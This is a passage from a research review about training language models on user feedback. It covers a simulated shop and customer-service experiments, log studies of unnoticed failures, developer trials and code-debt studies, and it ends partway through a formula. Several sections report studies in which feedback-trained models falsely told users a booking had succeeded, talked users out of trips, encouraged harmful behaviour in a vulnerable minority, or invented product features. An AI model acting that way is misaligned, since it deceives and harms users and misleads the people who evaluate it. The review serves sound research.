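Kongsilp next added a "feedback sense", a second small model that judges the user's reaction. It is given the request, the user's words and what the user did next, but not the result. Training doesn't change it, so the shopping model can't alter how it is judged. In the first version, the user reacted plainly to the outcome, and the lives averaged 40 on day 14 after at most seven lessons each.

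Kongsilp then made the simulated user more realistic. A program drew each reaction at random, with odds that depended on the outcome and a persona, and Google's Gemini model put it into words. Some users now gave up politely when the model they were using failed.

The second version of the sense scored some of these give-ups as successes. In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The sense gave this reaction its top score with 92% confidence, so the model learned from the failed attempt. On their first night, three of the five lives each learned from between one and three such attempts. They scored between 0 and 3 the next morning and never recovered. The other two lives reached 55 and 57 by day 14, close to the oracle's 62.

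The models did not recover because every attempt fails once a model has stopped buying, so any lesson the judge accepts from then on is a failed attempt. In the three collapsed lives, at least 96% of all lessons were failed attempts.

The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm and thanks for the effort didn't count. On recorded reactions, it read 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. But it also recognised fewer real approvals, accepting 59% of plain acceptances instead of 70%. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

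Over the following weeks, the scores of the four good lives fell too, to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, while the oracle lives stayed near 62. Only 2% to 10% of the lessons in these four lives were failures, so wrong lessons are not an obvious explanation. The cause may be a shortage of lessons. These lives had about two a day, compared with the oracle's 20, because the judge accepted only 10% to 13% of the model's good attempts. However, lives with even fewer lessons had held their gains for two weeks in the earlier experiment. Testing an oracle restricted to two lessons a day would help settle the question, but Kongsilp didn't do this.

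### Failures the customer had thanked

The users in the shop always knew whether a purchase was right. To test what happens when they don't, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the model talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or orders in a database. The customer never sees the database, but the benchmark checks its final state. The third version of the sense chose the lessons for 30 days, in three lives with the model of 0.6 billion weights and three with a model of 1.7 billion.

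About 80% of the conversations chosen for training were failures, although the sense had correctly detected that the customers were satisfied. One customer asked the model to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't complete the task, but the customer replied that this was perfect and that they needed nothing else. Nobody in the conversation noticed the failure, and the training then taught the model to imitate it. This is the most direct evidence that unnoticed failures can push training in the wrong direction.

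The effect on the models is harder to interpret. Across all exam tasks, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% when it learned from customers and from 23% to 13% when it learned from the oracle. With only three lives in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The smaller model's success rate fell slightly less when it learned from customers than when it learned from the oracle. The contrast is clearest in the larger model's airline tasks, where all three oracle lives finished at 35% and the lives taught by customer reactions averaged 2%. Kongsilp tested the untrained models on this benchmark in a separate run but didn't follow one through the same 30 days of exams, so each fall is measured only against that life's first exam.

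The oracle's decline may come from selection bias. All of its lessons were true successes, but about three-quarters of them were airline tasks, because the small models succeeded there more often than in retail. The larger model improved on airline tasks and got worse at retail and at telecoms, which it never practised. This is only suggestive, because there were few lives and the exams were small. It does fit a general problem with learning only from successes, which overrepresent the tasks a model can already do.

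### How far the failed lessons explain the collapses

Kongsilp pooled the 97 two-week shop lives that had learned at least one lesson, and compared the share of each life's lessons that were failed attempts with its final exam score. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a life with a larger share of failed attempts always scored lower. Without the oracle lives, it was −0.61.

These figures overstate the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night is a better test, since all the lives start at about the same level. Of the 20 two-week lives taught by a feedback sense, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven finished between 0 and 3. Of the remaining 13, one never learned anything and finished at 6, and the other 12 finished at 28 or higher.

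The "collapse" was also a narrower failure than it sounds. Before training, the model bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks with the oracle, it bought something in 99% of them, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. The collapsed models bought something in 4% of them. So the lessons mostly taught the model whether to press the "Buy Now" button. One bad lesson may undo a habit like that more easily than it would damage a complex skill such as designing software, especially when there are only a handful of lessons.

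The study has other weaknesses. It has a single author, tiny models and usually three to five lives per condition. Kongsilp also wrote the simulated shopper, and set the share of users who give up after receiving nothing at half, before adjustments for their persona. The third version of the sense learned from a labelling guide containing an example almost identical to the give-up that the second had misjudged, so its better results in the shop aren't an independent test. With every judge except the oracle, the model also retried WebShop tasks that the judge had marked bad. This created extra training data, so part of the gap between the oracle and the other judges may come from that data rather than from the quality of their judgement.

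### Training on simulated approval

Older experiments with larger models showed that training on approval can teach a model to conceal failures. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's safety-trained chatbot. Another language model played the user and rated the replies, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on these ratings after each batch of conversations.

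In one of the four settings, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see, and users tend to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions it. Over several rounds of training, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, to talk them out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. This resembles the hidden installation error that Lang and colleagues analysed in theory, but here a real model learned the behaviour.

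The team also tried filtering out conversations that a second model classified as harmful before using the rest for training. This stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success in the booking task. But despite the filter, the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Williams and colleagues considered this harder to detect.

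Another experiment used therapy-like conversations in which most users gave good ratings to sound advice. Only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their character traits and encourage harmful behaviour in them, while treating everyone else appropriately. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no affected users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change from the original model.

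The main objection is that no real person took part. Language models played the users according to instructions about what to reward, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings, in which users ask for advice about risky behaviour, is unrealistic. They reply that training can teach a model to exploit even a small minority of users who respond this way. The booking task doesn't need that defence, because the limited view affects everyone, but real travellers would eventually find out that they had no ticket. The experiment therefore applies best to products that collect ratings before users can discover the truth. The team also found harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights after the same kind of training.

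In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted false claims by an assistant that helps users choose between products in a simulated marketplace. Users can see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the feature the user wanted, so they could tell whether its claims had any basis. Before training for immediate user satisfaction, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases where it had no information and 11.8% of cases where it had been told the feature was missing. After training, these rates rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. Liang and colleagues concluded from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers that training had changed the models' claims more than their beliefs. The training rewarded satisfaction straight after the conversation, whereas *RLHS* (2025) looks at the decisions users make afterwards.

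*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found several kinds of deception in models with 4 to 8 billion weights when evaluators judged mainly by final outcomes.

### A disputed experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), real people judged a language model's work on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long text by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. The researchers had the correct answers to the questions and an average of 34 tests per coding problem.

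No human rated outputs during the training runs, although people sometimes cite the experiment as training against hurried human evaluators. For the reading task, the rewards came from models trained on earlier human judgements. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, a rule the team chose because people checking code tended to write only a few simple tests. After training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to the reading questions, and 10 students had 10 minutes to judge each program.

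| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. When Wen and colleagues trained on the true result instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

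The programming result is the closest of these findings to architectural debt. After training, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which made them harder to read. The students relied more on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them. A reward for passing two easy tests doesn't depend on readable structure, so training can make the structure worse without lowering the reward.

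Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute much of this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Carroll also co-led the simulated-approval study, and the critics accept that training on user feedback can reward misleading behaviour. They object to how Wen's team trained the models. In the reading task, the software cut the stories so short that GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable. The reward models didn't receive the stories at all. The model being trained usually couldn't work out the right answer, and a persuasive wrong argument could get as high a reward as a correct one.

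The critics repeated the version with the general preference model, but used a newer Llama model and gave both that model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose. Shortening the stories had therefore prevented the model from learning to answer correctly, but it didn't reproduce the original result, in which accuracy fell as the reward rose.

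In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team defended the limited information as realistic, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long text. They also pointed out that shortened inputs are common in training software. The point about time reasonably describes some evaluators, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The reading results are weak evidence about ordinary training with human feedback, where a developer normally gives the model the material it needs.

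The programming results have more support. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or repeat the human evaluations for either task.

### Cause and frequency

These experiments can show causation because the experimenter decides what the model learns from. In Kongsilp's shop, two lives with the same random seed began with the same tasks and the same simulated user, and differed mainly in their judge. When one collapses after its first night and the other improves, the choice of lessons is a much better explanation than it would be in a deployed product, where the users, tasks and software all change at once. There is less evidence about larger models. In the experiments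 where a user or evaluator had a limited view, no model had more than 27 billion weights, and the models in the 2026 studies were smaller than that.

These experiments can't show how often deployed models learn from hidden failures, because the experimenter also chooses the users and the difficulty of the tasks. The 80% in the customer-service test, for example, depends on how often the assistant succeeds. Suppose, using invented rates, that customers thank the assistant after 40% of its successes and 20% of its failures. If it completes 11% of its tasks, as the larger Qwen3 model did in retail before training, about 80% of the thanked conversations are failures. If it completes 90% and customers thank it at the same rates, about 5% are. The share for a real product depends on how often its model fails at tasks that users can't check and how often they thank it anyway, neither of which can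 be learned from a simulation.

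## What users notice and report: conversation logs, trials and surveys

Logs of real conversations can show how often users overlook a failure, if someone identifies the failed conversations. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. The model labelled 63% as failures, and in 79% of those it found no overt sign from the user that anything was wrong.

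The conversations come from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting the collectors publish their chats without identifying details. Potts and Sudhof kept the English-language conversations and removed those that ended in an immediate refusal or were tagged in WildChat as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. They then sampled at random from the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the conversations. It is a much stronger model than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions that users were talking to.

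| Label | Meaning | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | The user noticed the failure and reacted | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | The user did not catch the failure or did not react | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | The user reacted to some problems and missed others | 5,557 | 9% |

A monitoring system that looks for complaints and corrections could find at least part of the problem in 21% of the failed conversations. Potts and Sudhof warn that it would catch just 12% of failures, but that is slightly too pessimistic because the mixed conversations also contain a complaint or correction.

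### The main types of invisible failure

Potts and Sudhof sort invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several. The most common is the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing although the model hasn't met their goal. The next two are the "silent mismatch", a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and the "confidence trap", a wrong answer that the model states with certainty and the user accepts. Each of the three is more common than visible failure. The rarer types include conversations that drift off the subject, loop without progress, contradict themselves or recover only partly from an error. Only 10 conversations went into the leftover category for failures with no recognisable pattern.

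"Invisible" therefore covers two kinds of failure. In a confidence trap, the user believes the wrong answer, so the failure goes unnoticed. In a walkaway, the user may have noticed that the answer was useless and gone to a search engine without reporting it. A developer could learn about unreported failures by asking users why they left, but asking wouldn't reveal unnoticed ones. Satisfied users also stop writing, so the annotator has to judge from the answer alone whether the user got what they came for.

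### How much of the 79% follows from the definition

In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message. These users couldn't correct the model or complain within the conversation, so any failure there was invisible by definition. In conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible.

Potts and Sudhof's own figures imply that one-message conversations account for most of the invisible failures, though they deny this. If all the failures in one-message conversations were invisible, and half of those in longer conversations were, then about 36,000 of the 49,000 invisible failures came from one-message conversations. The 79% figure therefore mostly reflects how many people never write a second message.

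The 50% figure better reflects how often people who continue a conversation let a failure pass, but it also has a selection problem. People with a complaint have a reason to write again, so longer conversations probably contain more than their share of visible failures.

### Labels from models

Three models first tagged each conversation with signals from a fixed list, such as "factual error" or "user expresses frustration". Opus 4.6 then assigned the final labels from a short report of these tags, without seeing the conversation. Potts and Sudhof chose this method because it produced the most agreement. On a test set of 10,000 conversations, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of failure labels when both worked from the report, compared with 86% when both read the conversations.

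Two annotators who read the same summary tend to agree even when the summary is wrong. Agreement was weaker at the first stage, where the models read what people wrote. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.49 for the "factual error" tag and 0.20 for the tag marking an assumption the model had made silently. The annotators also couldn't ask users what they had wanted, which matters most for the silent mismatch because that type is defined by the user's intention.

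### The test with current models

Potts and Sudhof tested whether these results apply only to old models by having Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the requests from 2,000 one-message conversations. The labelled failure rate was 41.7% for the original answers and under 10% for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but no user saw the new answers or could react to them. The high invisible share therefore results from the set-up and is not evidence of how today's users behave.

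The fall in the failure rate is more informative. Sonnet 4.6, for example, left 0.4% of the conversations stalled, compared with 8.3% for the original models, though it gave people more than they had asked for in 28% of cases, up from 17%. Some of the fall may still be an artefact of the judging, because Opus 4.6 judged its own answers and those of models about as capable as itself, and a judge is likely to miss mistakes that it would also make.

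The starting figure of 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the main sample, where the reported numbers imply that about 57% of one-message conversations failed. In a random sample of 2,000, chance would rarely shift the failure rate by more than two or three percentage points. The rate therefore seems to depend on how the conversations were sampled or labelled, and the headline 63% is best read as a rough figure.

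### Why software has the most visible failures

Of the ten most common subjects in the sample, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. The measure compares the number of visible failures in a subject with the number expected if failures of every type were spread evenly, so it doesn't give the share of coding failures that users notice. Potts and Sudhof suggest that code is easy to check and that the people who ask for it are often experts who are inclined to object. A programmer can run a script and paste the error message into the chat, while someone who asks for a short story has no equivalent test.

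This makes coding chats a good source of data on crashes, but not on faults that appear later. In the invented cases of the discount rules, the slow query and the payment field, nothing has gone wrong by the time the conversation ends. An annotator with only these chats would probably label all three as successes, so failures of this kind are missing from the 63%. A programmer who comes back a year later for help with the damage will probably open a new conversation, which may contain nothing that links it to the old one.

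Potts and Sudhof worry more about subjects with few visible failures, because mistakes there may go unchallenged. Similarly, in software, a low rate of complaints about a model's design work could mean that the designs are good, or that nobody has had to change them yet.

### How often people give feedback

Estimates of how often users comment on an answer range from under 1% to nearly all messages, depending on what counts as a comment. The thumbs ratings that Nam and colleagues counted at Google are at the low end. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) counted anything in a user's message that referred to the quality of the last answer, including a rephrased request. One author read 223 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of chats with 25 models, and found feedback in 77.

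| Type of feedback | Cases |
|---|---|
| The user repeats or rephrases the request | 37 |
| The user asks for something the answer should have included | 24 |
| The user says the answer is wrong and how to fix it | 18 |
| The user says the answer is wrong without explaining | 13 |
| The user approves or says thanks | 9 |

Users told the model what to do differently in only 18 of the 101 cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a language model search the full million conversations. It found feedback in about 115,000, which is 34% of those long enough to contain any but less than 12% of the total. The search was rough. In a test on the hand-labelled conversations, 43% of the passages it picked out were correct, and it found 58% of the real feedback.

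Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. They counted 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback, and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. This seems to conflict with Potts and Sudhof's finding that half of the failures in longer WildChat conversations drew no overt reaction. However, the sample is small, and a user who asks for more detail gives feedback on one shortcoming but may miss a factual error in the same answer, so a log can contain a lot of feedback and still leave out most failures.

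Measuring the share of errors that users mention requires a separate count of the errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite one such count for a small-talk bot that Hancock and colleagues built in 2019. In 100 conversations, annotators marked 48 errors by the bot but only 11 pieces of feedback from its partners. Even if each piece concerned a different error, the partners didn't mention 37 of the 48 (77%). They were hired crowdworkers, so they had little to lose from a wrong answer. The newer logs contain more than twice as much feedback per conversation, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect feedback to become more common as models improve. Without a count of errors in those logs, it isn't clear whether users now mention a larger share of them.

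In the survey for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 35% of the ChatGPT users who explained why they hadn't submitted feedback didn't know they could, and 27% lacked the time or interest. People who have never noticed the feedback buttons rate neither good nor bad answers, which shrinks the data without necessarily biasing it. Lack of interest is a bigger problem if users still report annoying failures but not mild ones. Behaviour such as copying an answer is also ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) formally models a copy as requiring both that the user liked the answer and that they chose to act on it, so a user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it.

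### What the feedback is worth in training

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three language models on about 8,400 exchanges in which the user had approved of the answer. A human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The users' approval contributed a small part of this gain. The originals had never been trained to hold a conversation, so almost any chat data would have helped them. For the largest model, which had 7 billion weights, GPT-4 preferred the version trained on approved answers to the original in 78% of comparisons, and preferred a version trained on the same number of randomly chosen chats to the original in 75%. Two other automatic judges put the gap between the two versions at 6 and 4 points.

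Liu and colleagues looked at complaints instead. They took conversations in which a user had objected to an answer and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write a new one. In one version GPT-4o-mini was given the objection, and in the other it was given only the original request. They then trained smaller models on the new answers and tested them on the benchmarks MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. The results below are for Vicuna-7B trained on WildChat conversations.

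| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that had drawn objections | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the objection in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The last method was the best on short questions and the worst on hard ones. Liu's team suggest that the WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the instructions less closely. The method closest to a basic feedback loop, which just encourages praised answers and discourages criticised ones, made almost no difference on the short questions and lowered the score on the hard ones.

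These results are still disputed. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such tests undervalue feedback because the models doing the scoring often fail to recognise the corrected answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a deployed chatbot whose developers trained small models to predict reactions such as emojis and requests for a new answer. They say that how to use these signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open research question.

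Newer methods try to learn more from each user reply. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes one that gives the model the user's follow-up message and measures how much more or less likely each word of its earlier answer becomes. If a user asked for "yes" or "no" and got a sentence, the follow-up "I said yes or no only" should make the extra words less likely, and training then discourages those words in particular. This could make complaints far more informative, but the method needs a follow-up message, and a silent failure often doesn't produce one.

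### Developers' judgement of their own speed

A trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that even experienced programmers can fail to notice when AI slows them down. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) restate in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

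Time is one of the easier things to judge, since a developer can look at a clock. If developers are wrong even about whether AI saves them time, their impression of how maintainable the code is deserves less trust still. This is an inference, because the trial compared perceived with measured speed and didn't test how many faults in the AI's code the developers noticed. It also concerned the tools of early 2025 and people who already knew their projects well.

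METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning group, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer, and by 4% for the new group, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low, because the developers chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to join, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some of them.

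The tasks on which AI would have made the most difference were the least likely to enter the data, so outcomes were missing not at random, as they are in a feedback loop. The bias understated AI's benefit here, but in a loop that counts silence as success it overstates the model's performance. Because of this selection, the gap between perceived and real speed hasn't been measured reliably for current tools.

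### What surveys of developers can establish

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and found that estimates of AI's benefit depended heavily on the question. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but when asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. One possible reason is that people who can build a dashboard in ten minutes build some that nobody needs. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had given at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

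The sample was not random. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's staff and their contacts were much more likely to take part. Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, which had spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's data, called the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

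Surveys are more useful for learning what kinds of failure people run into. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 66% named AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, and 45% said debugging AI-written code took them more time. Near misses are therefore a common experience, but the survey can't show how common they are in the code itself, because respondents could only report the ones they had found. The percentages would fall if a model's errors became harder to spot.

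Records of people's actions avoid some of these weaknesses. The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed 300 million work events from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that companies that introduced AI agents wrote 30% more lines of code but didn't complete measurably more tasks or features. The share of proposed code changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled, and review comments per proposal rose by 35%. The average time to review and merge a proposal rose from about 7 days to 10.5, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

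Reviewers thus found more to object to, either because the code had got worse or because they were checking it more carefully. Their comments explain what is wrong with particular lines and sometimes discuss design, so they would make better training examples than a thumbs down. But the comments are stored in the company's review system, and if the maker of the coding assistant can't see that system, it won't learn about the failures from them.

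### Under-reporting in medicine

Medical researchers have measured how many failures go unreported. Doctors and patients can report suspected drug side effects to a regulator, and researchers can compare these reports with a fuller count, such as one from a close study of patients in one hospital. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions had gone unreported. In general practice studies that separated reactions by severity, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95%.

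A doctor who reports a drug reaction has to notice the symptom, suspect the drug rather than the illness, and find time to write the report. A programmer who reports a slow query has to do much the same. Reporting rates for drugs can't be used to estimate those for software, because doctors have professional duties that chatbot users don't, and patients usually know when they feel ill. But the comparison does show that severe failures can go unreported even when trained people are supposed to look for them. Researchers can also check drug reports against a separate, fuller count, which is usually missing for chat logs.

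### Whose conversations a developer may use

A developer may receive a report and still not be allowed to train on it. Under their standard terms in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic could not train on data from business customers or from programs that call the models directly, unless the customer agreed. They could train on consumers' chats unless the user opted out. GitHub excluded data from business customers of its coding assistant, Copilot, and Cursor offered a privacy mode that kept a user's code out of training. Companies revise these terms often.

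There are good reasons for such exclusions, including trade secrets and privacy, but they remove some kinds of failure more than others. Companies have most of the large databases, heavy traffic and ten-year-old code. Suppose, using invented figures, that crashes and scale-dependent failures are equally common, and that business accounts produce half of the crashes and 90% of the scale-dependent failures. Excluding those accounts leaves five crashes for every scale-dependent failure, even if users notice and report every failure. Giving more weight to the consumer data helps only if it includes failures like the missing ones. It may not, since a student's weekend project, for example, may never have a table with 10 million rows.

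Under OpenAI's consumer terms at the time, if a user who had opted out of training rated an answer, the company could train on the whole conversation. For users who had opted out, the conversations available for training therefore included only those with a rating, which left out failures in conversations they didn't rate.

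## Failures that surface late: evidence from code repositories and production incidents

A chat log ends when the user stops writing, but the code from the chat may run for years. A software project's repository stores its files and every past change to them, so researchers can follow AI-written code long after the conversation and look for faults without waiting for a complaint. Automatic tools can count untidy lines across thousands of repositories, but they are much worse at recognising a misplaced module boundary, a query that will be too slow next year, or a payment field whose meaning has changed.

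### How architectural debt builds up

In the invented shop, the model put the discount rules in the orders module, which saved the day it would have taken to write a separate module. Without the separate module, every later change to the discounts takes an extra half day for each part of the program that has come to depend on this layout. No parts depended on it when the model finished, but 18 did a year later, so extending the discounts to subscriptions took nine extra days. A feedback loop that rewarded both speed and code that was kept would have scored the shortcut higher than the separate module.

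Researchers can't tell from the code on its first day whether the shortcut was a mistake, because that depends on whether anyone will need to change the discounts. They have to use indirect evidence, such as warnings from programs that check code, the later history of files, the opinions of maintainers, and experiments in which a model builds on its own earlier work.

### Nearly half a million warnings

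Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for faults in 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) that one of five coding assistants had written or co-written. The commits came from 6,299 public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers identified these commits by the assistant's name in the commit's records, for example in the author's email address or a co-author credit. Two of the researchers checked 99 of these attributions by hand and found them all correct. The method misses AI-written code that a developer pasted in without credit.

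The team ran standard checking programs on the files each commit changed, before and after the commit. It counted a warning as new if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed. It found 484,366 new warnings. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", patterns such as unused variables that make code harder to maintain. Another 6.0% concerned errors that could stop the program, and 4.7% concerned security. Only 9.1% of the commits added any warnings, and those that did added 17.5 on average.

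The team then searched the latest version of each project and found that 22.7% of the warnings it could track were still there. The share was similar for warnings less than three months old (21.3%) and more than nine months old (22.8%). These figures compare different warnings rather than following one group over time, but the pattern suggests that developers either remove a warning fairly soon or leave it for a long time. Developers didn't always fix the more serious faults first. In one project, a developer took only hours to remove code that silently discarded errors, while in another, a reference to a nonexistent variable, which crashed the program whenever that line ran, lasted 42 days.

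The survival rate is a rough figure. The researchers checked 99 warnings by hand, and the paper's accuracy scores imply that 48 of these had survived, about twice the overall rate. One possible reason is that a few huge commits supply a large share of all the warnings but a smaller share of the checked ones. The method also counts a warning as gone if someone deleted the whole file. It covers commits from every branch, so warnings in drafts that nobody adopted may count as gone too.

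Liu and colleagues didn't compare the AI code with human code, because they couldn't reliably identify commits made without AI. The study therefore can't show that AI leaves more debt than people do. The assistants' commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed.

The study also doesn't cover architectural debt, which Liu and colleagues list among the things their tools can't detect. A checking program can flag an unused variable because the evidence is in the code. But whether the discount rules belong in the orders module depends on what the shop will want next year, so the same program could pass them without a warning. To train a model to produce fewer code smells, a developer can run the checkers seconds after it writes the code and include the result in the reward, but nobody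 can do that for problems that depend on future requests.

### Files that people leave alone

Another way to look for debt is to count how often people later have to change the code. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026), Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared 508 files created by AI agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects during the same period. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the human-created files, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 181 of the 1,543 changes to the agents' files and 284 of the 1,695 changes to the human-created files. People made 83% of the changes to the agents' files.

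At face value, these results count against the idea that AI-written code needs constant repair. Sawada and colleagues mention two other possible explanations, that developers avoid files they find hard to understand and that some of the files are hardly used. A loop that rewarded code for surviving unedited would count an untouched file as a success whichever explanation was true.

The study isn't a good test for architectural debt. The monthly comparison stops after six months, while the shop's discount rules caused trouble after a year. It also includes only new files, but the model's mistake was to put the rules in an old one. And when a bad layout makes a change harder, much of the extra work happens in other files.

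Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan a comparison that does include architecture. Despite its title, the paper contains no results. It is a registered report, which sets out methods and hypotheses before the research begins. AI agents will redo tasks that people completed before 2021, and the researchers will compare the two versions for complexity, duplication, modularity and known architectural faults. The early date makes it very unlikely that AI helped with the human versions, but it also means that some of the human solutions may be in the models' training data.

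### Passing the tests and failing the review

An experienced maintainer can sometimes spot a bad design before it causes trouble. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often maintainers object to code that has passed its tests. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, gives models real problems from open-source Python projects and runs tests on their solutions. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions as if deciding whether to accept them, without knowing who or what wrote each one.

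The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier, and this time accepted only 68%. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models still scored about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

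A training system that used the tests as its reward would have given these rejected solutions full marks. But not all of the rejections are evidence of debt. Some maintainers objected to style or verbosity, while others found that the solution broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for architectural decisions. The models had only one attempt, while a human contributor can normally respond to comments. METR doesn't claim that models can't pass review. The newest model in the test was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share for current models could be different.

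### Models that build on their own code

Architectural debt should be easier to see if a model has to extend its own program several times. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems that arrive in stages, with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the model builds a tool for searching Python code, then has to add JavaScript and C++, and later three more languages. It will have to rewrite much of the program if it scattered rules about Python throughout instead of keeping each language separate. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the model has to choose the layout.

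The researchers measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in very complex functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

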